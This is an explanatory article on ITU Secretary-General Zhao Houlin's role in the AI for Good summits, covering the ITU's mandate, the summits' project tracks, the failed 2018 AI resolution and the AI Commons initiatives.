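# Zhao Houlin and the AI for Good summits, 2018 to 2022

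## The ITU, its Secretary-General and the summit before 2018

The AI for Good summits are yearly meetings on how artificial intelligence might help with poverty, hunger, disease, schooling and the environment. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technology, started them in Geneva in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions. Zhao Houlin (Houlin Zhao in many sources), a Chinese engineer, headed the ITU from 2015 to 2022 and was the summits' most senior host for their first six years.

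The summits take their agenda from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. Mols (2017), in *AI for the Common Good*, described the first summit as an inquiry into what AI could contribute to goals meant to "end poverty, protect the planet, and ensure prosperity for all". The goals are broad enough to cover some of the work of almost any UN agency, which made them a convenient shared agenda for a telecommunications body that wanted to bring health, food and disarmament officials together.

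### What the ITU does and who decides

The ITU dates from 1865, and most of its work has little to do with AI. Radio signals cross borders and interfere with one another, so the agency allocates bands of the radio spectrum and registers frequencies and satellite orbits. It also develops technical standards, which it calls Recommendations, so that networks and equipment from different countries work together. Its third job is development, which means giving technical help to countries whose networks are poor or missing. A separate bureau handles each job. eTrade for all's *New management team takes helm at UN tech agency* describes the development bureau's task as mobilising efforts to connect the billions of people still offline.

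The agency has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups. Under the ITU's constitution, companies may join the technical work, chair meetings and take part in adopting Recommendations, but only states send delegations to the Plenipotentiary Conference, where each has one vote. The conference meets every four years to set general policy, the strategic plan and spending limits, and to elect the five top officials and the Council, a body of 48 states that governs between conferences.

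The ITU's power to impose rules is narrow. Apart from the constitution and a companion convention, only two sets of regulations bind the member states, one on international telecommunications and one on radio. The constitution's list of purposes does not mention AI, but it does include spreading the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to all the world's inhabitants and working with other international organisations on telecommunications in the "global information economy and society". Read generously, those clauses cover a summit about AI, but not rules for the people who build AI systems. The states were slow to agree even on much weaker measures. They failed to settle on an AI resolution in 2018 and adopted one, Resolution 214, in 2022. They still set the agency's priorities, and at the conference of November 2026, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network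 Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, they included AI standards among those for the next four years.

### The Secretary-General's powers, and Zhao's career

The Secretary-General directs the General Secretariat, acts as the agency's legal representative, coordinates its activities and answers to the Council for its finances and administration. The ITU's *General Secretariat* page lists organising key meetings, communications and strategic planning among the secretariat's duties. For a subject like AI, the Secretary-General's useful powers are convening people, assigning staff to the topic and speaking about it in public.

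The Secretary-General cannot adopt a standard, because the constitution leaves that to the standardization sector and its members. The states that elect him also separately elect the directors of the three bureaux, so he has to work with colleagues he did not choose. He chairs a committee on which they and his deputy sit.

Governments nominate their own candidates for ITU office, but once in office they may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and member states must not try to influence them. The rule does not show how any particular official behaved, but it does mean that Zhao's words at the summits should be read as the ITU's rather than China's unless there is evidence to the contrary.

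Zhao rose through standards work. He was born in Jiangsu in 1950, studied in Nanjing and at the University of Essex, and worked as an engineer in a design institute of China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications before joining the ITU's staff in 1986. Member states elected him director of the standardization bureau in 1998 and again in 2002, and he served as Deputy Secretary-General for eight years from 2007. They elected him Secretary-General in October 2014. He took office on 1 January 2015, won a second and last term in late 2018, and left at the end of 2022. The ITU records that member states re-elected his successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, in November 2026.

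### Who ran the summits

Within the ITU, the summits were the responsibility of the standardization bureau, Zhao's former department, then led by Chaesub Lee. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference elects new leadership team* (2015) lists Lee among the directors whom the states elected at the same conference as Zhao, so he was not Zhao's appointee. Lee sounded pessimistic at the 2017 summit, where he told the audience that his colleagues had tried to design for security and privacy, but that security was "already gone", privacy was hard to achieve by design, and ethics by design was a challenge too.

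XPRIZE co-organised the first summit and supplied several of its most optimistic speakers. When the ITU (2017) announced the event in March, its UN partners included the human rights office, UNESCO and UNICEF; by June there were twenty partner agencies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, carried the webcast. In *Artificial Intelligence For Good*, the journalist Catherine Saez (2018) listed the ACM, XPRIZE and the UN agencies as partners in organising the second summit.

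The summit grew out of contacts between the ITU and the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a prize competition for AI projects. Several accounts name the Canadian technology investor Stephen Ibaraki as the summit's founder. The programme on the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) page lists Ibaraki as moderator of the opening session, with a welcome address by Zhao.

The evidence suggests that Zhao's role in the summit was modest. He welcomed the delegates, gave opening remarks, and signed the foreword to the official report jointly with Marcus Shingles, the chief executive of XPRIZE. His official biography, the ITU's *Houlin Zhao*, credits him with bringing universities into the membership, moving the agency towards paperless work and expanding remote participation in meetings, but not with founding, designing or running the summits. As head of the secretariat, he could presumably have denied the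 project staff and attention, so he deserves some credit for backing it. The themes, speakers and projects are harder to trace to him, and it is safer to assume that Lee's bureau and the partners chose them.

### The 2017 summit

The first summit ran from 7 to 9 June 2017. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), it drew more than 500 people from governments, companies, universities, UN agencies and civil society, and women made up a third of participants and speakers. The ITU's press release for the opening day, *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), described the summit as an "inclusive global dialogue" that would also look at how to develop AI safely and ethically. Saez reported that when the second summit opened, the ITU said the first had been meant to start a conversation and the second was meant to find solutions.

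The speakers disagreed about how close human-level AI was. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a Swiss-based AI researcher, expected robots to outsmart people soon. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal thought human-level AI was still very far away, and Gary Marcus of New York University argued that there had been little real progress towards it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley used the story of King Midas to warn that a very capable machine will carry out the purpose people give it, and that people have a long history of specifying the wrong one.

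Zhao's own contribution was mild by comparison. In opening remarks covered by Intellectual Property Watch's *Summit*, he said that AI would matter for reaching the SDGs and that dialogue between UN agencies and industry was essential. He added that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed a special advisory committee on AI, which might find the summit's results useful. According to the official report, he also wanted rich and poor economies, large and small firms, universities and start-ups to work together, and he contrasted human imagination with machines whose output depends on the data they receive. An ITU head could have said most of this about broadband or mobile phones, and his call for cooperation matches the emphasis on universities and smaller companies in his biography.

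Margaret Chan, then in her last weeks as head of the World Health Organization (WHO), gave the sharpest warning. She accepted that AI could speed up drug discovery and the reading of scans, but said the enthusiasm for smart machines in medicine reflected the outlook of wealthy countries and private companies. She said she had visited many countries where clinics had no electricity or running water. She asked what use an early diagnosis of breast cancer would be in a country with no specialists, no treatment, or medicines nobody could afford. She doubted that a machine would ever imitate real compassion. She also pointed out that governments regulate medical devices heavily, that a patient cannot sue a machine for malpractice, and that mining large amounts of health data threatens patients' privacy.

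Chan's question about treatment is the hardest one for AI for Good, because better AI does not answer it. A diagnostic tool can work perfectly and still make no difference if there is no hospital to treat the patient. The number of projects the later summits produced is therefore an incomplete measure of their success, which also depends on what happened once those projects reached clinics and farms.

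Other speakers wanted rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, noted that no multilateral standards covered military uses of AI. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-analysis initiative, could foresee international "soft law" and perhaps one day a convention on AI. He also suggested a global fund to pay for AI tools for the most vulnerable. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington objected that any fixed set of rules would soon fall behind the technology. Neither Zhao nor his staff had the authority to write such rules, but they could publish the proposals in a report and invite the participants back.

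### The digital divide

One theme of the 2017 summit was central to the ITU's own work: the digital divide, the gap between people and countries that have internet access, devices and skills and those that do not. According to the official report, AI systems need vast amounts of data, which exist only where life has largely gone digital, and that requires affordable broadband. Developing countries might therefore gain the most from AI and also lose the most. Guterres also warned in his video message that they ran the highest risk of being left behind.

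Shingles told the summit that three billion people were online, which he put at about half the world's population. He said Google, Facebook and Qualcomm were working to connect everyone within seven to ten years, using balloons, drones and satellites. The longer of those two deadlines falls in 2027. The ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of humanity, now use the internet and that 2 billion remain offline.

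The average hides most of the problem:

| Share of people using the internet, 2026 | |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |

Lack of coverage explains only a small part of this. About 97 percent of people are within range of at least a 3G mobile signal, so people without that coverage make up at most about one in eight of those who do not use the internet. The rest are more likely to be held back by cost or a lack of devices or skills. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income, compared with a global median of 1.2 percent. Newer networks are spread far less evenly. 5G reaches 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones.

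### From a conversation to a focus group

The 2017 summit led to one concrete result, a focus group on machine learning for 5G and other future networks, which the ITU set up afterward through its ordinary standards process. Thomas Wiegand, who directed the Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, had suggested to participants that the use of machine learning in communications was ready for standards.

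A focus group is a temporary body that does the early work on a possible standard. The ITU's ordinary standards work takes place in study groups, which are permanent and belong to the members. A focus group is also open to non-members, such as university researchers and start-ups. It collects examples, agrees on terms and drafts technical reports or specifications, but it cannot adopt a standard. It passes its drafts to a study group, whose members may revise them, approve them as a Recommendation or take no action.

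The route worked in this case, and the group's drafts led to several Recommendations, beginning with Y.3172, which sets out an architecture for building machine learning into networks. Network operators and equipment makers already sat in the ITU's study groups and had their own reasons to want a common design. Farmers, nurses and teachers did not sit in those groups, and the summit's proposals for them would need users and money from elsewhere.

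## 2018: four project tracks, 35 proposals and a dispute over mandate

The second summit took place at the ITU's headquarters in Geneva from 15 to 17 May 2018, and its organisers set out to find some of those users. In *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for ‘good’ focus of Global Summit* (2018), which it released on the opening day, the ITU promised a "matchmaking exercise" between problem owners and solution owners. Problem owners are bodies, such as aid agencies or ministries, with problems that AI might help to solve, and solution owners have techniques that might solve them.

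### How the summit picked its projects

The first day was for speeches, panels and demonstrations. On the second, four "breakthrough teams" of experts ran parallel tracks on satellite imagery, health, cities and trust in AI. On the third they pitched their projects to the full meeting. According to ITU's *Action-oriented AI for Good Global Summit gets off to roaring start*, mentors would judge each proposal on five points:

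- whether it was feasible
- whether it could grow
- whether it addressed a truly global challenge
- how much advocacy it had behind it
- whether it dealt with a market failure beyond the reach of government and industry

None of the five criteria covers whether a problem owner had agreed to use the result, which is an odd gap for a matchmaking event. A team with a good idea and a persuasive speaker could do well on all of them.

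Amir Banifatemi, who led the XPRIZE foundation's AI work, explained in Communications of the ACM (2018) that its prize competitions had inspired the format. Teams presented proposals to an audience, which tested their feasibility and timing and looked for next steps. Banifatemi expected the projects to take between six months and three years. When the ITU announced the results, it named no funder or budget for any project.

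The ITU also wrote that the teams had conceived the proposals at the summit, which seems to overstate the summit's role. According to the ITU's own programme, the teams had looked for projects before the event, and several speakers seem to have arrived with work already under way.

The ITU's planning slides name the members of the steering, programme and outreach committees. Those named include two ITU officials, Reinhard Scholl and Fred Werner, along with Banifatemi, Stephen Ibaraki, Stuart Russell and others. Zhao is not listed.

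### The 35 proposals

| Track | Team leads | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Stuart Russell | 4 |
| Health | Marcel Salathé, Ramesh Krishnamurthy, Sameer Pujari | 15 |
| Cities | Renato de Castro, Alexandre Cadain | 7 |
| Trust in AI | Huw Price, Francesca Rossi, Stephen Cave | 9 |

The satellite track had the fewest proposals and probably the clearest ones. ITU's *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018) describes three applications: predicting and preventing deforestation, tracking livestock, and supplying data for micro-insurance for small farmers. An insurer that can judge a harvest from images does not have to send an assessor to every small farm. The fourth proposal was a "global service platform", shared infrastructure so that each new satellite project would not have to build its own. Problem owners were also easy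 to find. World Food Programme staff spoke in the sessions on poverty and agriculture, and a project manager from The Forest Trust presented a system for monitoring tropical deforestation.

The fifteen health proposals included plans to detect impending vision loss and osteoarthritis, combine medical data and respond to outbreaks. One speaker wanted to use AI to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. Another presented an app for identifying snakes, so that medical staff would know what had bitten a patient.

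The seven proposals in the cities track were more loosely related. They included support for minority and other languages, measures against gender violence, simulated cities for testing projects, and an "Internet of Cities" through which local governments could copy one another's successes. Banifatemi also lists blockchain-based decision-making by citizens and using AI to enhance cultural heritage. A single feasibility test could probably not cover all of these.

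The trust team divided its subject into three dimensions. The first was whether people affected by AI trust its developers, the second was trust across national, cultural and organisational boundaries, and the third was whether AI systems themselves deserve trust. The programme lists nine proposals, three under each heading. Under the first, Ezinne Nwankwo, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, presented a poultry app for East African farmers. Under the second, researchers from Cambridge and Waseda University planned to compare the stories that different cultures tell about AI. Under the third, Krishna Gummadi and Adrian Weller proposed to study what "fairness" in automated decisions means in different cultures. Most of this was academic research that would produce papers and comparisons, which a ministry or aid agency could not use directly.

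To support the nine projects, the team planned an incubator, trustfactory.ai, where people from different disciplines would work together on trust. Banifatemi wrote that the universities of Cambridge and Padova would lead it, and called it the second leg of the infrastructure for spreading AI worldwide. The first leg was a shared pool of data and tools, which participants first discussed at this summit. The ITU already had a more modest resource, an AI Repository for projects that advance the SDGs, and held two information sessions on it during the summit.

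Banifatemi promised that the 2019 summit would take stock of progress. *AI for Good Global Summit 2019 参加報告* (金子, 2019), a participant's report for Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee, lists the 35 proposals and a new focus group on AI for health as the two main results of 2018. This short table entry is weak evidence about 35 separate projects, but it counts the proposals themselves as an achievement and names no project that had started. Two companies from the health track, Ada Health and Your.MD, presented again in 2019, when Ada said that six million people used its health app, but neither case shows that the summit was responsible for the company's progress.

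### From a health platform to a focus group

The ITU-WHO Focus Group on AI for Health came from a study platform that participants in the health track had discussed, not from the track's fifteen proposals. The platform would be open to anyone interested and supported by the ITU and the WHO. It would collect examples of AI in healthcare and identify the data formats the tools needed to work together. The focus group moved the emphasis from collecting examples to testing medical algorithms.

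Hospitals need a common test to compare companies' claims about their systems. At the 2019 summit, for example, a director from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, said that its system for supporting doctors' decisions had reached 95 percent accuracy. A hospital can compare that figure with a rival's only if both systems were tested on the same cases and scored the same way.

金子 sets out the group's method in five steps. Skin cancer, one of the uses that Chaesub Lee of the ITU's standardization bureau mentioned in 2019, can serve as an illustration:

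1. People who work on the problem, such as dermatologists and software developers, form a community around it.
2. The community invites specific AI proposals, in this case programs that detect skin cancer.
3. It settles the test, including a reference set of data and the measures for scoring. For skin cancer the data might be images for which doctors already know the diagnosis.
4. It publishes a report on the evaluation and the results.
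5. It promotes the practical use of AI health tools.

Besides accuracy, the group wanted to check a program's robustness (whether it copes with poor or unusual input), its uncertainty (how certain its answers are), whether anyone can explain its answers, and whether it works on patients unlike those in its training data. The skin-imaging company 3Derm Systems told the 2019 summit that covering different ethnic groups requires diverse data. The test data also needs to be diverse, because a program that fails dark-skinned patients could still score highly on a reference set that includes few of them.

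Data was the hard part. Lee said the group's key mission was to establish good practice in accessing and using health data. By 2019 the group had 11 topic groups, on subjects including breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease, and eye and skin conditions.

This idea most likely got further than most because the ITU could set up a focus group through its ordinary standards process and the WHO had officials leading the health track. Livestock tracking and the Internet of Cities had no similar arrangements. But even a perfect benchmark would not answer Margaret Chan's question about treatment.

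### What Zhao said, and who came

Zhao opened the summit by telling the audience that it was "action-oriented and solution-focused" and that "we're looking for concrete projects". Saez reported that Zhao also described AI as moving out of the laboratory into daily life, driven by big data, with "serious implications for privacy and security". He then discussed crop yields, natural disasters and diagnosis, and said he hoped AI would help bring broadband to the people who most needed it. The remarks that Saez reported included no plan for addressing the privacy problem.

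Mukhisa Kituyi, head of the UN's trade and development body, was more specific about what poorer countries lacked. He said some societies were discussing 5G while others struggled to get 3G, and he also wanted a solution to the lack of regulatory frameworks and privacy laws. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor at the WHO, was keener on AI than Chan had been, but asked governments for "appropriate guardrails".

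The last day of the summit, 17 May, was also the ITU's annual World Telecommunication and Information Society Day. In *Message from ITU Secretary-General*, Zhao (2018) wrote that AI would greatly change the economy and society and that it brought both opportunities and challenges. He wrote that the ITU wished to work with researchers, industry, governments and UN agencies "to bring the benefits of AI to all". The message is a few sentences long and contains no specific commitments by the agency.

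In his closing speech, according to the ITU's live captions, Zhao called AI for Good a global movement and said "it is unstoppable". He used "unstoppable" again in the press release a week later. He told the audience that the summit had built support for more than 30 projects, and that they all had data in common: "Without good data, we cannot have good AI."

Zhao admitted that few participants had come from Africa. He had promoted the summit at a meeting there the week before, too late for most African experts to arrange the trip. He insisted that low attendance did not mean a lack of work, since young African engineers were already busy with AI, and said that the ITU had to "work much harder" to reach regions like theirs. The admission was his most useful remark at the summit, because it identified a failure that the ITU could fix, at least by sending invitations earlier. The summit was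 meant to match problems with solutions, and many of the problems were in Africa, but the speakers from Nairobi, Kampala and Cairo were among the few participants from the continent.

Zhao put attendance at more than 800 people from more than 60 countries. 金子 gives more than 700 people from 49 countries, and Banifatemi wrote of "500+ attendees". The sources do not explain the gap, though some of it might come from people who registered without coming, or who came only for the 17 May celebration. Even the lowest figure exceeds the roughly 400 that the planners had expected. The planning slides list 93 countries for the 2017 summit, so the second summit drew more people from fewer countries, unless the 2017 figure also includes people who watched online.

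### The failed AI resolution

The ITU's member states met in Dubai from 29 October to 16 November 2018 for their Plenipotentiary Conference and re-elected Zhao unopposed on 1 November. The Internet Society's *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018* (2018) compares three draft resolutions on AI that were before the conference.

The Arab States wanted the largest role for the ITU. Their draft gave AI high priority, named the AI for Good summit among the activities the ITU should organise, and instructed the Secretary-General to develop "regulation, guidelines, studies, and standards". They also asked for a repository of datasets to help developers deal with bias, and for an AI Readiness Index to measure how prepared governments were to use AI in public services. The United States wanted the ITU to stay away from regulation and governance altogether. In its draft, it described the social, economic and ethical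 issues around AI as "beyond the remit of the ITU" and noted that other bodies, including the OECD, were already studying AI. The European draft supported cooperation and information sharing, provided that the ITU kept within its mandate and did not duplicate other agencies' work.

Negotiators tried to merge the three. ITU's *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists eleven revisions of the working text between 1 and 12 November. Staff from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, attended the conference and reported that the talks began in good humour and then stalled over the word "regulatory". When European and American delegations argued that it was too early to let the ITU set standards for AI, the secretariat confirmed that several study groups were already doing so.

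By the final plenary, the dispute had narrowed to a single clause. Its supporters wanted to state that the ITU's work on AI would exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies" (quoted in RIPE Labs, 2018). RIPE Labs is the website of a regional internet address registry that, like ICANN, had an interest in keeping the ITU's role small, but the ITU's official *Minutes of the seventeenth Plenary Meeting* (2018) support both accounts on the main point. Delegates had also disagreed about the readiness index and how to describe the summit, but they settled those questions in informal talks that evening.

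The case for a wide ITU role came mainly from African and Arab states and Russia. Tanzania's delegate argued that AI depends on telecommunications and that the ITU should not abdicate its responsibility to study it. Russia's delegate objected to developed countries dictating to developing ones what the ITU would do. Samantha Dickinson, a consultant on internet governance, explained in *Recap of the 2018 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2018) that private firms in rich countries make most digital services, and many poorer governments cannot yet tell whether those services are useful or harmful. These governments wanted advice from a source they trusted, and they trusted the ITU more than they trusted rich countries.

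The United States, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the European group wanted clear limits, pointing out that AI reaches far beyond telecommunications. Dickinson added that the ITU's staff and delegates know networks rather than finance or human trafficking, and that the agency had a history of trying to expand into other bodies' territory. According to Global Partners Digital's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2018* (2024), civil society groups wanted open and inclusive forums to handle such subjects, and they regarded the ITU as closed. The summit was open to non-members, but states might later write rules without them. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, cited the AI summit as one example of how far the ITU had moved beyond its formal responsibility for telecommunications.

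Both sides had a point about expertise and trust, but the excluding clause was a poor remedy. The ITU's legal adviser warned that its broad wording could in practice limit core activities, especially standards work. The fear behind the clause also seems exaggerated, because the ITU could not have imposed rules on AI developers even without it. But guidance from a UN agency can influence national laws, which is presumably what both camps had in mind.

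Zhao spoke three times in the AI debate. He said that the ITU had held both summits at the request of industry and with its sponsorship, not at a member state's request or on its own initiative. He had told the UN Secretary-General that it was still early to consider regulation. Later in the night he added that the ITU would begin regulatory work only if industry asked for it. This promise was meant to reassure the Americans and Europeans, but it is a strange one for the head of an intergovernmental body to make, and it fits badly with the summit's picture of governments, companies and civil society as equal partners. It also weakens his warning in May about privacy and security.

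He proposed a compromise that would delete the disputed part and ask the Council to study where the ITU could contribute to AI within its mandate. South Africa, Ghana, Jordan, Tanzania and Egypt were willing to accept it. The United States objected that all member states should decide such a question, not just the limited number on the Council. Canada thought the step premature, and the European group preferred no resolution to one without agreed limits. Zhao thus shared the Americans' reluctance to regulate and the Africans' wish to keep the mandate open. The minutes record no Chinese intervention in the AI debate, so they are not evidence that his position was Beijing's.

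The chairman proposed closing the debate without a resolution, and Zhao advised the delegates to agree. The meeting ended at 5.25 in the morning. Japan's delegate had already pointed out that the ITU's current AI studies could continue without one, and Zhao said the agency would keep working with industry and other UN bodies. Until the states passed Resolution 214 in 2022, the summits relied on sponsorship and partnerships.

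## 2019: AI Commons and the problem of scale

Microsoft was the only platinum sponsor of the third summit, held in Geneva from 28 to 31 May 2019. Jean-Philippe Courtois, its head of global sales and marketing, gave an opening keynote, and the company had a large stand and gave more presentations on later days. Courtois said that Microsoft had put 115 million dollars into AI programmes for the environment, people with disabilities and humanitarian work. He also showed a farming system that uses drones and sensors, and argued for rules on facial recognition. 金子 found Microsoft the most conspicuous company there. A sponsor that speaks on the main stage can present its products to visiting officials as the obvious answer to their problems, though nothing suggests that Microsoft picked the summit's projects.

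ITU announced more than 2,000 participants from over 120 countries in *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019). 金子 gives more than 2,300 people from over 90 countries, and at least 6,000 more online. On either count, attendance had roughly tripled in a year. The number of UN partner agencies had risen from 20 at the first summit to 37.

The summit had five breakthrough tracks, and 金子 lists the hosts and results of each:

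| Track | Hosts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | WHO | More work for the existing focus group on AI for health |
| Education | Iridescent, an American non-profit | Two training programmes |
| Human dignity and equality | UNESCO, UNICEF and others | A promise of policy guidance on AI and children's rights |
| Scaling AI | Ocean Protocol, a cryptocurrency project, and others | A target of 50 projects with 100 countries in five years |
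| Space | XPRIZE | First steps towards shared data requirements and principles for AI in space |

The education projects were the most tangible because they had partners and money. One would teach AI to 8,000 children and parents. It had $825,000 in commitments and was seeking another $500,000, and Google was one of its partners. The other would recruit 1,000 mentors from industry, with $325,000 committed and the chipmaker NVIDIA taking part. This was progress, since the ITU had named no funder for any of the 35 proposals of 2018. However, the targets measured people and hours of training, not what the families later did with AI.

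### What Zhao said in 2019

Zhao's list of dangers grew longer in his statement for the opening day: privacy, trust, job displacement, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and social manipulation. His answer to all of them was that "safe, trusted and inclusive AI" would take "unprecedented collaboration" between governments, companies, universities and civil society. A convenor would naturally ask for this, but it is vague. The ITU doesn't run the labour ministries and budgets that mostly deal with job losses, or the arms-control talks that deal with autonomous weapons.

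The phrase was probably the agency's standard line. Zhao's deputy, Johnson (2019), used almost the same sentence near the end of *WIC2019*, a speech given in China that October. Guterres (2019), in *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit*, warned more bluntly of wider income inequality and less access to work for millions of people.

Away from the summit, Zhao's interest in AI was more technical. Eleven days before it opened, his message for the ITU's annual day was about the "standardization gap", the agency's term for poorer countries' weaker role in making and using standards. Zhao (2019), in *WTISD 2019*, said AI would make the coming 5G standards more useful.

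Zhao made his most substantial claim at the end of the summit, when he said that "AI and data need to be a shared resource" if people were serious about scaling AI for good. Others had made related points. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, wanted companies to avoid data monopolies. Timnit Gebru, then at Google, presented experiments in which AI systems were worse at recognising dark skin, a failure that better data could help correct.

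But according to 金子, Chaesub Lee of the standardization bureau had said at the same event that telecom operators held the most valuable data in the world and did not share customer data even within their own companies. Operators are among the ITU's oldest constituents. If they would not share data between their own departments, a speech by Zhao was unlikely to persuade them to share it with outsiders, and he had no power to make them.

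The closing session also returned to the digital divide. Lee, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (then head of the development bureau) and Anousheh Ansari, the new chief executive of XPRIZE, spoke about "the other 50%", the half of humanity without the benefits of digital technology. 金子 reports that they pledged to solve the problem together in 20 to 30 years. Ansari's predecessor had given the 2017 summit a shorter and probably less realistic timeline, saying that companies were working to connect everyone within seven to ten years.

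### Why pilot projects do not spread

AI Commons was based on a diagnosis made the year before. Digital Watch's *Projects in action* summarises a 2018 session in which Stuart Russell said that the main difficulty was turning pilot projects into global services. Projects often ended as publications that were filed away while the problem continued. He argued that AI researchers did not know how to foresee obstacles outside the laboratory and needed experienced "shepherds" to guide them.

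Fred Werner, the ITU official responsible for strategic engagement in Lee's bureau, described the same difficulty in ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020). He wrote that deploying a solution across developing countries was harder than building it in a high-tech lab, given the harsh conditions and the social, financial and political difficulties there. He expected a solution to take a few years to develop, a few more to spread and a few more to have an effect. The total, about ten years, was all the time left before the 2030 deadline for the SDGs.

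According to ITU's *'Roadmap Zero' to AI and data commons*, all four of the 2018 teams proposed a common platform on which later projects could build. The health team, for example, wanted a shared laboratory environment. Without such a platform, the reasoning goes, each new team has to find its own data, computers, test methods and partners, and most run out of money or patience before they finish.

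### What AI Commons would share

AI Commons was a non-profit organisation, which its founders developed at meetings in Dubai and Montreal in early 2019 and announced at the summit. In its closing press release, the ITU listed what participants would share: datasets, testing and simulation environments, AI models and software, and storage and computing power. 金子 describes a plan in three stages, called Connect, Build and Scale. A ministry that wants early warning of crop failures can illustrate how it was supposed to work:

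1. The ministry, as the problem owner, states its problem precisely, and a "community hub" puts it in touch with AI specialists and with owners of relevant data, such as weather records. The specialists can start from trained models in a common repository.
2. The data owners open their data under agreed rules of access. The specialists try out their system in a "sandbox", a shared environment that already contains algorithms, training data and computing power.
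3. If the system works, investors and governments help to pay for its spread. A benchmark database called ImpactNet stores model datasets and solutions, so that researchers elsewhere can adapt them.

The weak point is the second stage, because the data owner takes most of the risk and it is unclear what it gets in return. The press release contained a promise to "align incentives" but no explanation of how. The Living Library's *Introducing ‘AI Commons’* quotes Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE as wanting an open effort in which everyone could take part, "like a Linux effort". The comparison makes the plan look easier than it is, because anyone can copy Linux for free and many of the programmers who improve it also use it. Sharing patients' records can break privacy law, a company may lose an advantage by giving its data away, and somebody has to pay for computing every time a project runs.

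The ITU's list of supporters had 23 names, counting the ITU itself. They included XPRIZE, the Montreal AI institute Mila, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the standards arm of the engineering body IEEE, the McGovern and Botnar foundations, Ocean Protocol, PwC and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. The list was strong on research and philanthropy, but it had no government ministry and no UN agency apart from the ITU, so the most likely problem owners were missing. It also had no large cloud company, not even the summit's platinum sponsor, although the plan depended on shared computing. Only two supporters, Wadhwani AI in India and Sahara Ventures in Tanzania, clearly came from poorer countries.

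### The ITU's own initiative and Project Zero

Eight months later the ITU set up a programme with nearly the same name and purpose as AI Commons, the Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons. The ITU traces the demand for this programme to the 2019 summit. The ITU's standardization advisory group discussed the idea in September 2019, and about 100 people from industry, universities, governments, UN agencies and standards bodies worked out its structure at a roundtable in Geneva on 30 and 31 January 2020. Banifatemi, who had spoken for AI Commons, became the initiative's chair, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

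ITU's *Join the Global Initiative on ‘AI and Data Commons’* describes three workstreams. "Repositories" would collect knowledge and directories of experts, projects and standards. "Marketplaces" would connect users to existing markets for datasets and AI models, and study what might induce owners to contribute. The incentive problem was therefore still open a year after Zhao called for sharing. The third workstream, "Projects Scaling", began with three projects:

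- **Project Zero** was a global service platform for analysing satellite images.
- **Project One** would support the growth of Technovation, which teaches young women and families to use AI on problems in their communities.
- **Project Two** would help the XPRIZE Pandemic Alliance to collect data for responses to pandemics such as COVID-19.

Projects One and Two supported partners' existing programmes. Only Project Zero would have created new shared infrastructure, so it is the best test of the idea.

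It began with the satellite team of 2018. *AI and Satellite Imagery*, by Russell, Zolli and colleagues, set out the data that each task would need. To predict deforestation, a model would train on images of cleared forest and roughly weekly images of the same places from the year before. It would learn which changes tend to precede clearing, perhaps a new track into the trees, and look for them elsewhere. To track livestock, and so reduce cattle raids and fighting between groups, a model would need images with the cows and herds marked, plus GPS readings from some herds to help it recognise the same herd over time. A third model would estimate crop yields for insurance against flood and drought.

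Much of the work is the same in all three cases. Somebody has to obtain the images, store them, run a model on each new batch and deliver the results. The platform would do this once for everybody, and a new project would need only its own question and labelled examples. A service that worked in one country could then open in the next at little extra cost.

That last step is less certain than the first ones. A model trained on one kind of forest may do badly in another, and a warning about illegal clearing is useful only if a forestry agency has rangers to send, which shared computers do not provide. Werner accepted that satellite tracking needed "massive-scale collaboration and significant funding", but he did not say in his article where the money would come from.

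Neither body seems to have built the shared pool of data and computing:

| | AI Commons | Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Independent non-profit | ITU programme |
| Start | Announced May 2019 | January 2020 |
| Joint venture | Global Data Pledge, 2020 | Global Data Pledge, 2020 |
| Later work | A challenge on trust in AI, 2025 to 2027, and a licence for training data | Project Resilience, launched October 2021 |

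The page of ITU's *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons* presents Project Resilience, a plan for a "public AI utility" to help communities prepare for environmental, health and economic threats. It mentions no satellite service, and the last event it lists is the project's launch. The initiative may still formally exist, but there is little sign of activity since then.

AI Commons is still active, but its work is now rather different. AI Commons' *Initiatives* includes a licence, in development in 2026, that would specify what permission an AI developer has to train on a given model or dataset. In its manifesto of March 2026, AI Commons tells people that they are the source of AI. In 2019 the task was to persuade owners to open their data. By 2026 AI companies had taken a great deal of data without asking, and the organisation had turned to helping people control how others use their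 data. The change makes sense, though it leaves Russell's problem with pilot projects unsolved.

### A driving test for AI

The 2019 summit also led to an ITU focus group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving, which started work that October. Johnson said it had strong backing from China. The Autonomous Drivers Alliance had been a gold sponsor of the summit, and its founder, Bryn Balcombe, presented the group's plans. This shows one way a sponsor's subject could become an ITU subject, though it does not discredit the work.

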